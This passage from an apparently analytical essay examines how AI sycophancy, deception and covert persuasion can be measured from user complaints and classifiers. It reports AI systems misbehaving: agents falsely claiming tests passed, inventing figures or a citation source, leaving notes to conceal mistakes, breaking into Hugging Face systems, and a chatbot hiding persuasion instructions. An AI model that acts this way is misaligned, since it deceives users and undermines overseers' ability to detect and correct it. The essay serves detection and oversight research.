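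Agreement on personal matters is much less likely to produce complaints. The best evidence comes from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Cheng and colleagues tested. It already sided with people whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the researchers took their imagined conflicts from such cases. Yet the public backlash came only with the April 2025 update, five months later. OpenAI's rollback removed the flattery that people had complained about and restored an earlier version of the model, which may well have still sided with users who were in the wrong.

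When people do complain about this kind of agreement, they often describe its effect on someone else. One Reddit user described people drifting away from friends who are trying to help, while ChatGPT tells them that those friends are the problem. Relatives and friends may notice more, as the mother in Utah did, but they can't rate the responses with a thumbs button.

Developers could learn more by asking users "Did this reply give you any reason to think you might be wrong?" instead of "Was this reply helpful?", which measures approval. Users who enjoyed the flattery can still answer the first question because it is about what the reply contained. A model could learn to add a token objection before agreeing, which would make the answers less reliable. But if a high share of users answered "no" after conversations about personal conflicts, developers would know to check those conversations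 for sycophancy, even if every one had a thumbs-up.

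## Deception and covert influence, which users can rarely see

A user who enjoys flattery has still read the flattering text, but a user deceived by an assistant sees only what looks like an ordinary answer and has nothing to report. Complaints about deception can therefore come only from people who noticed it at the time or found out later.

Users discover some deceptions without looking for them. If a coding agent says that the tests passed when it never ran them, the program may fail the next day. But if an assistant summarizes a lease and deliberately omits the clause that lets the landlord raise the rent, the tenant may not find out for a year. By then she may blame the landlord, or herself for not reading the lease.

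Because users rarely notice deception, the number of complaints is hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant deceives users in 10,000 sessions a month, users discover 5% of these cases, and 2% of those discoveries lead to a complaint. The developer receives 10 complaints. A new version then deceives users just as often but more convincingly, so they discover only 1% of cases and the developer receives 2 complaints. The developer could mistake this 80% drop for an improvement in the model's honesty.

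There is some direct evidence that users miss misalignment. OpenAI had AI judges review ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. Users had described some of the problems the judges found and revealed others only through a change in tone, but in some cases the misalignment seemed imperceptible to the user. These users were already displeased with something, so users who stay content throughout a conversation probably miss more.

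### Reviews that report false answers

Users do write about false answers when they recognise them. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) looked for such reports in reviews of 90 apps with AI features, including chatbots, image generators and educational apps. The reviews dated from January 2022 to December 2024.

| Stage | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| All reviews collected | About 3,000,000 |
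| Contains a word for an AI feature, such as "bot" or "answer" | About 350,000 |
| Contains a phrase that suggests false output, such as "made up" or "makes no sense" | About 20,000 |
| Chosen for two people to read | 1,000 |
| Confirmed as a report of a hallucination | 350 |

The researchers chose the 1,000 by giving each of the 20,000 reviews a relevance score. A review scored higher if it had an AI word and an error phrase in the same sentence, if its vocabulary matched topics about false output, or if its tone was strongly negative. A rating of one or two stars raised the score further when other clues suggested a hallucination.

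The two readers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, and the researchers sorted the confirmed reports into seven categories.

| Category | What a sample review describes | Share of the 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A travel guide said Paris is the capital of England | 38% |
| Nonsense or irrelevance | A request for a science-fiction plot produced a list of farm animals | 25% |
| Fabrication | A recipe app invented a spice called "solar-salt" | 15% |
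| Self-contradiction | An event was on Saturday, then on Tuesday | Part of the other 22% |
| Break in persona | A work assistant began using slang and emojis | Part of the other 22% |
| Malformed image | An avatar had three hands | Part of the other 22% |
| Repetition | A chatbot typed "hello" endlessly | Part of the other 22% |

These categories are broader than the usual meaning of hallucination, since an assistant that starts using emojis hasn't stated anything false. They also overlap. Massenon and colleagues classify a sample review about a picture of a five-legged dog as fabrication, although they have a separate category for malformed images.

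The confirmed reports averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting a hallucination. Massenon and colleagues take this gap as a sign of how much hallucinations damage users' opinions. That is plausible, but their scoring favoured angry reviews with low ratings, which probably created part of the gap. A five-star review that calmly mentioned an invented source would have been less likely to be among the 1,000.

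### The arithmetic of the study

Massenon and colleagues estimate that about 1.75% of the 20,000 filtered reviews report a hallucination. They divided the 350 confirmed reports by 20,000, although nobody had read 19,000 of those reviews. If the readers' labels are right, 1.75% is a minimum, because the calculation counts every unread review as not reporting a hallucination.

How far the total might exceed 350 depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000 reviews, which the paper describes in two ways. One passage describes a random sample that represents each type of app in proportion, which would make the best estimate 35%, or about 7,000 reviews. According to another passage, the 1,000 were the reviews with the highest relevance scores. If the scores were at all accurate, the remaining reviews would contain a smaller share of reports, and the total would be between 350 and 7,000.

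That is a twentyfold range, even before correcting for labelling errors. The range is about 0.01% to 0.2% of all 3 million reviews, and it leaves out every report the keyword filters removed.

Massenon and colleagues also report a puzzling precision of 0.65, which they explain as 65% of the reviews their method prioritised reporting hallucinations. But the readers confirmed 350 of 1,000, or 35%. They rejected the other 65%, so someone may have swapped the two numbers.

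There is a more charitable explanation. The researchers also give a recall of 0.78, and both figures could be right if the method had flagged only some of the 1,000 reviews:

$$0.78 \times 350 = 273 \text{ correct flags} \qquad\qquad \frac{273}{0.65} = 420 \text{ flags in all}$$

A second, stricter cut-off that passed 420 reviews would fit the reported scores, but the paper doesn't mention one. If there was none, the method flagged all 1,000 reviews, so its precision was 0.35 and its recall within that pool was 100% by definition.

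Even if the recall of 0.78 is correct, it covers only the reports in a pool that the method itself had selected. A review such as "It told me my flight was on Tuesday. I missed it." contains no word for AI and no phrase like "wrong info", so the first filter would probably have removed it. As in the Replika study, the researchers don't report checking the reviews they discarded, so recall across all reviews is unknown.

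A developer could still write tests from the 350 reports, as Massenon and colleagues suggest, without knowing how common hallucinations are.

### What users mean by "lying"

None of the study's seven categories is about deception, although its title suggests that subject. The researchers searched for "bot is lying", among other phrases, and listed that one under confusion and distrust. In their topic model of the confirmed reports, "lie" appeared alongside "made up", "invented" and "not real". The sample review for that topic reads: "I think the AI just made up that story, I can't find it anywhere."

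Massenon and colleagues don't count how often reviewers used the word "lie", but in their samples it usually seems to mean a false statement, not necessarily an intentional one. The reviewer who couldn't find the story had good evidence that it was false, but none that the assistant had any reason to mislead him.

Even if a classifier found every review that accuses an assistant of lying, and no others, almost all of those reviews might describe hallucinations rather than deception.

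Suppose a user complains about a travel assistant, "It lied about the fare." The developer would first need the transcript to find out whether this was deception. The transcript might show that the user had asked about different dates, or that the assistant had given the right fare and the airline had then raised it.

If the answer was false, the developer would need evidence that the model had the right answer. Suppose the search results listed a ticket for $90, and the assistant said that the cheapest cost $140. It may have misread the list. If the system prompt also included a line about the company earning more from expensive tickets, the developer could remove that line and ask again many times. If the model then reliably finds the $90 ticket, a lack of ability doesn't explain the first answer.

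The developer would also need a pattern, because deception is systematic and one wrong fare may be an accident. Honest mistakes might favour the expensive ticket in about half of 20 conversations with a wrong answer. If 18 or more favoured it, chance would be a poor explanation, since a fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 20 tosses only about once in 5,000 attempts. The pattern could still have an ordinary cause, such as a price list from before a sale. Removing the line about earnings would also help distinguish this from deception, because an old price list would keep producing the same errors.

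OpenAI's reports on its own models show that logs can reveal much more than user complaints. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a model that couldn't find earnings figures for a California county and invented them. Another model worked out an answer by writing code, but its instructions asked for a citation, so it uploaded a file of its own to cite.

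A user would have seen a wrong number in the first case and perhaps a strange link in the second, and might have complained that the assistant "made things up". But the log of the second case shows that the model had an answer and invented a source for it to satisfy the instructions, which comes close to deception even if the answer was correct. OpenAI also found notes that a model in training had left for its future self, with advice such as "Be transparent only if asked". The company said these notes served to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour.

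### How agent misbehaviour came to light

The agent misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 came to light mainly through internal checks and outside researchers, not users' complaints. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four had happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of those only in August or September. In the most serious case, agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and an internal security alert three days later led OpenAI to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One OpenAI team had noticed early signs in May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know the significance of those signs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment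 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports another case, which outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered when they found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Fortune (2026) describes how others traced the agents to more websites. Many of the agents were in training or internal tests, so they had no customers to complain.

Developers are also the main public source on agents in ordinary use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* used an AI agent to search public documents, and the researchers believe most of the 24 incidents it found happened during real use. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. But the researchers kept only incidents with enough detail, which favours developers, who have the logs, over users, who usually have only their own account.

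### An experiment in covert persuasion

An assistant can also influence people without saying anything false, for example by slipping arguments for one side into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether this changes people's political views and whether they notice it.

The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The chatbot was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, when the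 subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The hidden instruction came from the people running the chatbot, not from the model's training, so this wasn't misalignment in the strict sense. But the researchers knew exactly what the chatbot had been instructed to do and to whom, which is an advantage over any collection of complaints.

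| Effect, compared with people who got no persuasion | Hidden, over eight weeks | Open, in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Felt the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Felt the chatbot was biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

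Hidden persuasion barely changed people's opinions. The measured change was 1 point, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true change could well be zero. The more sensitive three-question measure showed a small effect.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the app. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation that mentioned the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic saw more arguments but were no more persuaded.

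### Whether people noticed the slant

Participants noticed the hidden persuasion only slightly. People in the hidden-persuasion group agreed more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by an average of 0.13 points on a five-point scale. This is equivalent to about one person in eight answering one point higher. Only about half of those who answered had received an argument for the assigned side. If that half accounts for the whole difference, their ratings were about a quarter of a point higher on average.

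Ordinary users would probably notice even less than these participants, who had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information and who reported their views on basic income in weekly surveys. A suspicious participant might not have learned much by asking the chatbot, because the default model kept its instructions confidential in the researchers' tests.

People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, but there was no clear difference in how much they trusted it or how many messages they sent. A company that tracked only trust and message counts would have missed the effect.

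Asking directly about persuasion and bias worked better, but only because the researchers could compare the answers with those of people who had used an unmodified chatbot. They needed about 2,000 responses to detect the difference, so one person's remark that an assistant "feels a bit biased" would have been almost no evidence. The researchers also didn't ask what the chatbot was biased about.

The chatbot argued for basic income with 519 people and against it with 903, depending on what each person already thought. If they had written reviews, some would have complained of propaganda for the policy and others of propaganda against it. A topic model run on those reviews would probably have grouped these complaints under political bias, and a developer who saw complaints from both sides might have concluded that the chatbot was balanced.

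Clumsier influence is easier to see. Velez and colleagues contrast their chatbot with xAI's Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users could see that something was wrong without a control group. The same is true of much of the visible manipulation by companion chatbots.

The experiment is partly reassuring because the influence that few people noticed also had little effect. To have a larger effect, a company would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and Velez and colleagues expect more users would then notice. But they tested only one policy and a deliberately restrained instruction, and didn't train the model to be more persuasive.

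An earlier, shorter test gives more reason for concern. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to emphasise the benefits for mental health and not to volunteer the harms, while for others it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the hidden arguments about basic income. The effect was still 0.10 three weeks later and had mostly faded by the ninth week. People who used the one-sided version were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

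The chatbot had more influence here because people were already discussing the subject. This kind of slant may also be harder to report. Every sentence in a one-sided answer can be true, so a user would have to know already what the chatbot had left out.

Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could look for covert persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same prompts and checking whether its answers have become more political. The average participant had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks. But when the researchers replayed 100 real opening messages before the experiment, the chatbot raised the policy in 30 replies when arguing for it and 23 when arguing against it. An auditor could compare those replies with earlier ones and see the change in an afternoon. But the auditor would need several accounts with different political views to discover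 that the chatbot was arguing against each user's own opinion.

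## Classifier errors when the target is rare

The hypothetical flattery classifier had a specificity of 99.7%, but only a quarter of its flags were correct because complaints about flattery were so rare. The share of correct flags can be far lower if the complaint is rarer or the classifier is slightly less specific.

### Precision depends on the base rate

Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the classifier's recall and $s$ its specificity. The classifier correctly flags a share $rb$ of all reviews and wrongly flags a share $(1-s)(1-b)$. Its precision is therefore:

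$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + (1-s)(1-b)}$$

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 reviews, of which 1,000 report manipulation, and a classifier with 80% recall and 99% specificity. The classifier correctly flags 800 of those 1,000 reviews. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990, so about 7% of the flagged reviews report manipulation.

| Recall | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision |
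|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 100% | 99% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 80% | 99.99% | 800 | 100 | 89% |

Even with perfect recall, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,250 irrelevant reviews if most of its flags were to be correct.

A precision score from one collection therefore doesn't apply to another with a different base rate. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models use long-term memories of their users, reported 83% precision and 81% recall for an automated judge of sycophancy on 50 human-labelled samples. These figures imply that 31 of the samples were sycophantic and that the judge wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19, so its specificity was about 74%. If only one reply in a thousand were sycophantic, the same judge's precision would be about 0.3%.

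Hassan, Bashir and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Decoding User Concerns in AI Health Chatbots*, which compared two language models with human coders on reviews of eight health apps, including the symptom checker Ada and the therapy chatbot Wysa. Two people labelled 1,100 randomly chosen reviews (Cohen's kappa 0.66) and found only seven that raised a privacy or security concern.

BART, an older language model that worked from the category names alone, found all seven. But its precision was 3.18%, so it flagged about 220 reviews to find them. Its specificity was therefore about 80%, and in the million-review example it would raise about 195,000 false alarms.

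Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model since superseded, was more cautious and found four of the seven. Hassan and colleagues call its performance comparable to manual labelling because it sorted 89% of the reviews correctly into privacy concerns, other concerns and no concern, but labelling every review "no concern" would have scored 86%. Seven reports are too few to measure recall precisely, since finding four of them is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 18% to 90%. Newer models would probably do better, but a test this small could hardly measure the improvement.

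### Correcting the count

A team that only wants to know how common a complaint is might not mind false flags, because it can correct for them if it knows the error rates. The share of reviews that the classifier flags is $p = rb + (1-s)(1-b)$. Solving for $b$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models:

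$$b = \frac{p + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

In the worked example the classifier flags 1.079% of the reviews, and the formula returns the true base rate of 0.1%. However, the answer depends heavily on the specificity that the team enters:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected base rate | Implied reports |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.73% | about 7,300 |
| 99% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 98.5% | −0.54% | impossible |

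*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Here the denominator is large enough, at 0.79, but the numerator is small. It is the flagged share of 1.079% minus the 1% false-alarm rate, so a tiny error in either figure can be larger than the 0.079-point difference.

Measuring specificity precisely enough requires many labeled reviews. If the team checked the classifier on 1,000 irrelevant reviews, its specificity estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, wide enough to include every row of the table. To estimate the base rate to within half its value, the team would have to label about 240,000 irrelevant reviews.

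Reading a random sample of the flags takes much less work. In a sample of 1,000, about 74 would be real, which would put the total number of real flags between roughly 620 and 970. The team could then divide that total by recall to estimate how many real reports there were, without needing the specificity.

A corrected rate of zero can mean that the behaviour is too rare for the classifier to measure, rather than absent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points. Its classifier had a false alarm rate of 3.2%, and the researchers sensibly set the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share fell below that.

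If the classifier flags nothing, the formula can't recover anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check did not fail any of 100 test conversations, though human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125, but the pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. A team that gets a count of zero should first check that the count includes the model's findings.

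### False trends

Even when error rates are constant, a large change in the number of real reports may barely change the number of flags. If real reports in the worked example doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, flags would rise by only 7%, from 10,790 to 11,580. If specificity instead fell from 99% to 98.9%, flags would rise by 9% with no change in the number of real reports. An update to the classifier could easily cause such a drop, as could a news story that led more users to mention manipulation in passing.

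Pinterest faces this problem every day when it estimates what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Before accepting a sudden rise as real, Pinterest therefore labels the same posts again and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts. It also keeps the labelling model's version fixed when it can.

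Across Pinterest's policies, the measured violation rate correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so even a perfect count of complaints would not replace this kind of sampling.

### Agreement between models

Labelling reviews by hand is slow, so a team might ask several language models to label them and trust the labels the models agree on. de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) tested this with 11 models on four sets of 1,000 texts that already had human labels, in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of labellers.

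| Task | Alpha | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 0.90 | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 0.91 | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| Type of thing an encyclopedia entry describes | 0.93 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Why one scientific paper cites another | 0.68 | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| The same, with category names only | 0.57 | 74.9% | 76.3% |

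Agreement was almost the same on news stories and film reviews, but the majority made more than twice as many errors on news stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model on news but the second least likely to agree with the majority, so a team without human labels might have discarded it as an outlier. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which de-Marcos and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect.

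Judging why a scientist cites a paper is probably closer to judging whether a user feels manipulated, since both require inferring something the text may not state. The models agreed less on the citation task, and even less when they weren't given descriptions of the categories. The researchers have not yet tested the method on noisy real-world text, which would include most app reviews.

Models can agree and be wrong because they make the same mistakes. If a user writes "Love how it agrees with everything I say" sarcastically, all 11 might label it as praise. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. If $k$ models have an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, they are worth this many independent votes:

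$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem, because the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers.

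*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer, and the majority vote was less accurate than the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors, so agreement among better models may not be more trustworthy.

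Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question and found that models often repeated the same wrong answer.

Panels of models can still be useful. In Dobi and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of three models reduced some of the errors that individual models made, but scored slightly lower than a single human reviewer on F1. People can also use disagreement between models to find the texts most worth reading. Unanimous labels still need to be checked against human labels, which are the only way to measure how often they are wrong.

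### When the judge shares the fault

The models a company might use to detect sycophancy have been trained in much the same way as the assistants users complain about. A model that has learned to treat warm agreement as good might fail to recognise when another model is too agreeable.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*. They had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tutor simulated students who defended a mistaken belief, then asked both models to judge whether each tutor had given in. The researchers settled cases where the judges disagreed. GPT-5.2 had flagged none of its own 322 sycophantic replies.

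Kasneci and Kasneci attribute this mainly to a high threshold, since GPT-5.2 also missed 200 of 210 sycophantic replies by Claude. However, those 210 seem to include only replies that the researchers reviewed, which they did mostly when the judges had disagreed. The paper's overall rates imply that Claude gave about 317 sycophantic replies, and GPT-5.2 flagged 120 of Claude's replies in all. GPT-5.2 therefore probably caught more than a third of Claude's failures and none of its own.

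This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.2 recognised and favoured its own work. As a tutor, it gave in most often when students begged not to be told they were wrong, while Claude gave in most often when students misused jargon. A model that treats reassurance as kindness could reassure students too much when tutoring and later judge that reassurance favourably.

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models rate 3,000 replies to users of mental health, companion and coaching chatbots. The judges agreed least on empathy (alpha of 0.24), where a sycophantic reply is easiest to mistake for a caring one. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated replies from its own family about one point higher on a five-point scale than the other judges did. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated replies from their own families slightly lower than the others did. So self-preference varies between models. It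 may also be less common than it looks, since *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeded the level in a control group, and the rest could be ordinary poor judgement.

Using another company's model as the judge is only a partial remedy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

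More encouraging evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which used a language model to rate flattery and agreement in 10,019 conversations. In a sample checked by people, the model's ratings matched human ratings at least as well as human ratings matched each other. Models may therefore rate obvious flattery well but still be unreliable on gentle reassurance.

The problem is also smaller for complaints than for conversations, because a user who writes "it agrees with everything I say" has already judged the model to be sycophantic. The classifier has to recognise sycophancy itself when a happy user writes "it was so supportive when I decided to stop taking my medication".

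### Reading the flags

At half a minute per review, one person would need about 90 hours, or more than two working weeks, to read the 10,790 flagged reviews in the worked example. A company can reduce this time by running a second, more careful classifier on only the flagged reviews.

Suppose the second classifier keeps 90% of the real reports and removes 95% of the false alarms. This leaves 720 real reports and about 500 false ones, so precision rises from 7% to 59%, while overall recall falls from 80% to 72%. But the second classifier may well wrongly flag many of the same reviews as the first. If it removed only half of the false alarms, precision would be 13%. The team should test it on reviews that the first classifier flagged, since its score on ordinary reviews would be misleading.

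| Method | Reviews to read | Real reports among them | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 8,300 hours |
| One classifier | 10,790 | 800 | 90 hours |
| Two classifiers with similar errors | 5,715 | 720 | 48 hours |
| Two classifiers with different errors | 1,220 | 720 | 10 hours |

Having two people read each flag would double the reading time but find more defects. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people independently read 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were on both lists. They disagreed on 8 others, 7 of which contained a real defect that one reader had missed.

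### Auditing what the classifier left out

To estimate recall, someone has to read reviews that the classifier did not flag. The Replika and hallucination studies did not include this step. In the worked example, the classifier leaves 989,210 reviews unflagged, and 200 of them are reports it missed.

Lawyers use similar methods to search large collections of documents, and *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that they call the share of relevant items among the unread documents "elusion". Here the classifier missed a fifth of the reports, yet elusion is only 0.02%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a guarantee that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection ensures only 50% recall.

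The team would learn very little about recall from a small random audit. If the team read 1,000 unflagged reviews and found no missed reports, which would happen about four times in five, recall could still be as low as 21%. In 10,000 unflagged reviews, the team would typically find two missed reports, and recall could still be as low as 56%. The larger audit would take about 83 hours, almost as long as reading all the flagged reviews. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample with about 385 relevant documents. At one report per thousand reviews, the team would have to read about 385,000 reviews.

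The team can do better by auditing the most suspicious unflagged reviews at a higher rate. Pinterest selects posts partly by a risk score, then weights each one to correct for its chance of selection. Selecting posts this way raised the share of violating posts in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

Suppose 150 of the 200 missed reports are among the 50,000 unflagged reviews that the classifier scored highest. Reading 5,000 of those would find about 15, and each would represent 10 missed reports. The team would also have to read some of the remaining 939,210, because the classifier will give low scores to any kind of complaint it can't detect. If the team read 5,000 of these, each missed report it found would represent about 188, so this part of the estimate would remain rough.

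### Reproducing a complaint

Even a correctly flagged review is only a claim about an assistant. Suppose several users write that, since the last update, a homework assistant backs down whenever they say their teacher disagrees. Kasneci and Kasneci's benchmark could be used to test this, because it keeps a student's mistaken belief the same and varies the kind of pressure the student applies.

A developer could collect 300 such beliefs and give each to the old and new versions of the model. In one version of the conversation, the student replies to the correction with a neutral request to explain it again. In the other, the student says that the teacher disagrees. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote each reply then count how often it endorsed the mistake. The results might look like this:

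| Student's reply | Old model endorses the mistake | New model endorses the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 2% | 3% |
| "My teacher disagrees" | 8% | 20% |

Mentioning the teacher raised the error rate by 6 percentage points in the old model and 17 in the new one, which supports the complaint of sycophancy. If the new model had instead endorsed the mistake 14% of the time after a neutral request and 20% after the mention of a teacher, the effect of pressure would still have been 6 points. The update would then have caused a capability error by making the model worse at the subject.

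The developer should also run the test without the product's system prompt. If the difference between the versions disappears, the cause is probably a change to the product, like those behind the Claude Code complaints. If the old model backs down just as often as the new one, the users have found a real fault but are wrong about when it began.

If the behaviour doesn't appear in the test, the developer still needs the original transcripts before dismissing the complaint. The comparison also requires the old model, so outside researchers may not be able to make it once a company has retired that version.

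## Changes in categories and in the words users choose

Even a carefully tested classifier can become unreliable, because the feedback it classifies keeps changing. If flagged complaints about sycophancy double in a month, the assistant may have become more sycophantic, but the increase could also come from changes in users' vocabulary, in who submits feedback, or in the team's definition of sycophancy.

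### Four kinds of change

An update can change how a model behaves, and therefore what users complain about. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the assistant was too cold. A classifier trained on that spring's complaints about flattery would have had no category for coldness. It might have ignored the new complaints, or counted them as complaints about flattery because they also discussed praise and tone.

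Users also adopt new words. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) gives the example of "sick" and "fire", which can shift from criticism to praise. If users start to call flattery "glazing", a classifier trained on older complaints may miss the new ones, and the number of flags will then fall while the number of complaints stays the same. If users instead switch to a word the classifier already detects, the number of flags will rise.

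The mix of people giving feedback can change too. Suppose programmers complain of flattery in 0.3% of their reviews, and students in only 0.1% of theirs. If programmers go from 20% to 60% of reviewers, the overall rate rises from 0.14% to 0.22%, even though neither group complains more often. A changing mix of users might also have contributed to the rise in potentially disempowering conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged during 2025.

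A company can also suddenly change who gives feedback by redesigning its feedback form. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 50 million pieces of feedback on six services of the Chinese platform WeChat. About 67% of the feedback on the main messaging app reported a fault, compared with 11% for WeChat-Work, the version for workplaces. The researchers suggest that the main app's figure is high because users must choose a category step by step before they can write, which may put off people who have no fault to report.

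Finally, analysts change a category's definition. A team might at first count only praise as sycophancy, then decide to include taking the user's side in a quarrel. The old classifier will miss reviews that describe this, and a retrained one will flag more reviews in the same collection.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, set out the standard terms for these problems. If $X$ is the text of a review and $Y$ is its correct label, then:

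- Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$, the kinds of text that arrive.
- Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, how common each label is.
- Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the correct label for a given text.

If a model becomes more sycophantic, more reviews complain of flattery, which is label shift. New slang causes covariate shift, and a new mix of reviewers often causes both. Concept drift occurs when a category is redefined or when a word like "sick" reverses its meaning. Retraining on recent reviews can teach a classifier new slang, but people still have to decide what the category should include.

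### A doubling with no change in behaviour

Suppose 500 of a month's 100,000 reviews complain that an assistant flatters its users. Most say "too nice" or "agrees with everything", and the classifier detects only the 100 that use words such as "flattery" or "sycophantic". Newspapers then run a series of stories about "sycophantic" AI. The next month, the model is unchanged and 500 reviews again complain of flattery, but more of them use the word "sycophantic", so the classifier counts more complaints.

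| | Before the coverage | After the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints | 500 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 200 |
| False flags | 50 | 100 |
| All flags | 150 | 300 |
| Precision | 67% | 67% |
| Recall | 20% | 40% |

The extra false flags come from people who mention the news but have no complaint. Reading a sample of the flags wouldn't reveal the change in recall, because two-thirds of them are real complaints in both months. If the team still assumed 20% recall, it would divide 200 by 0.2 and report 1,000 complaints. Only an audit of the unflagged reviews would show that recall had doubled.

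News coverage could also make more people notice flattery and write about it. These effects multiply. If the chance of noticing rises by 25%, the chance of writing by 25% and the chance that the classifier catches the text by 28%, correct flags double, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.28 = 2. Complaints would increase by more than half without any change in the model. The most direct check is to run the same test prompts on the model every month and see whether its answers have become more flattering.

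### How quickly classifiers go out of date

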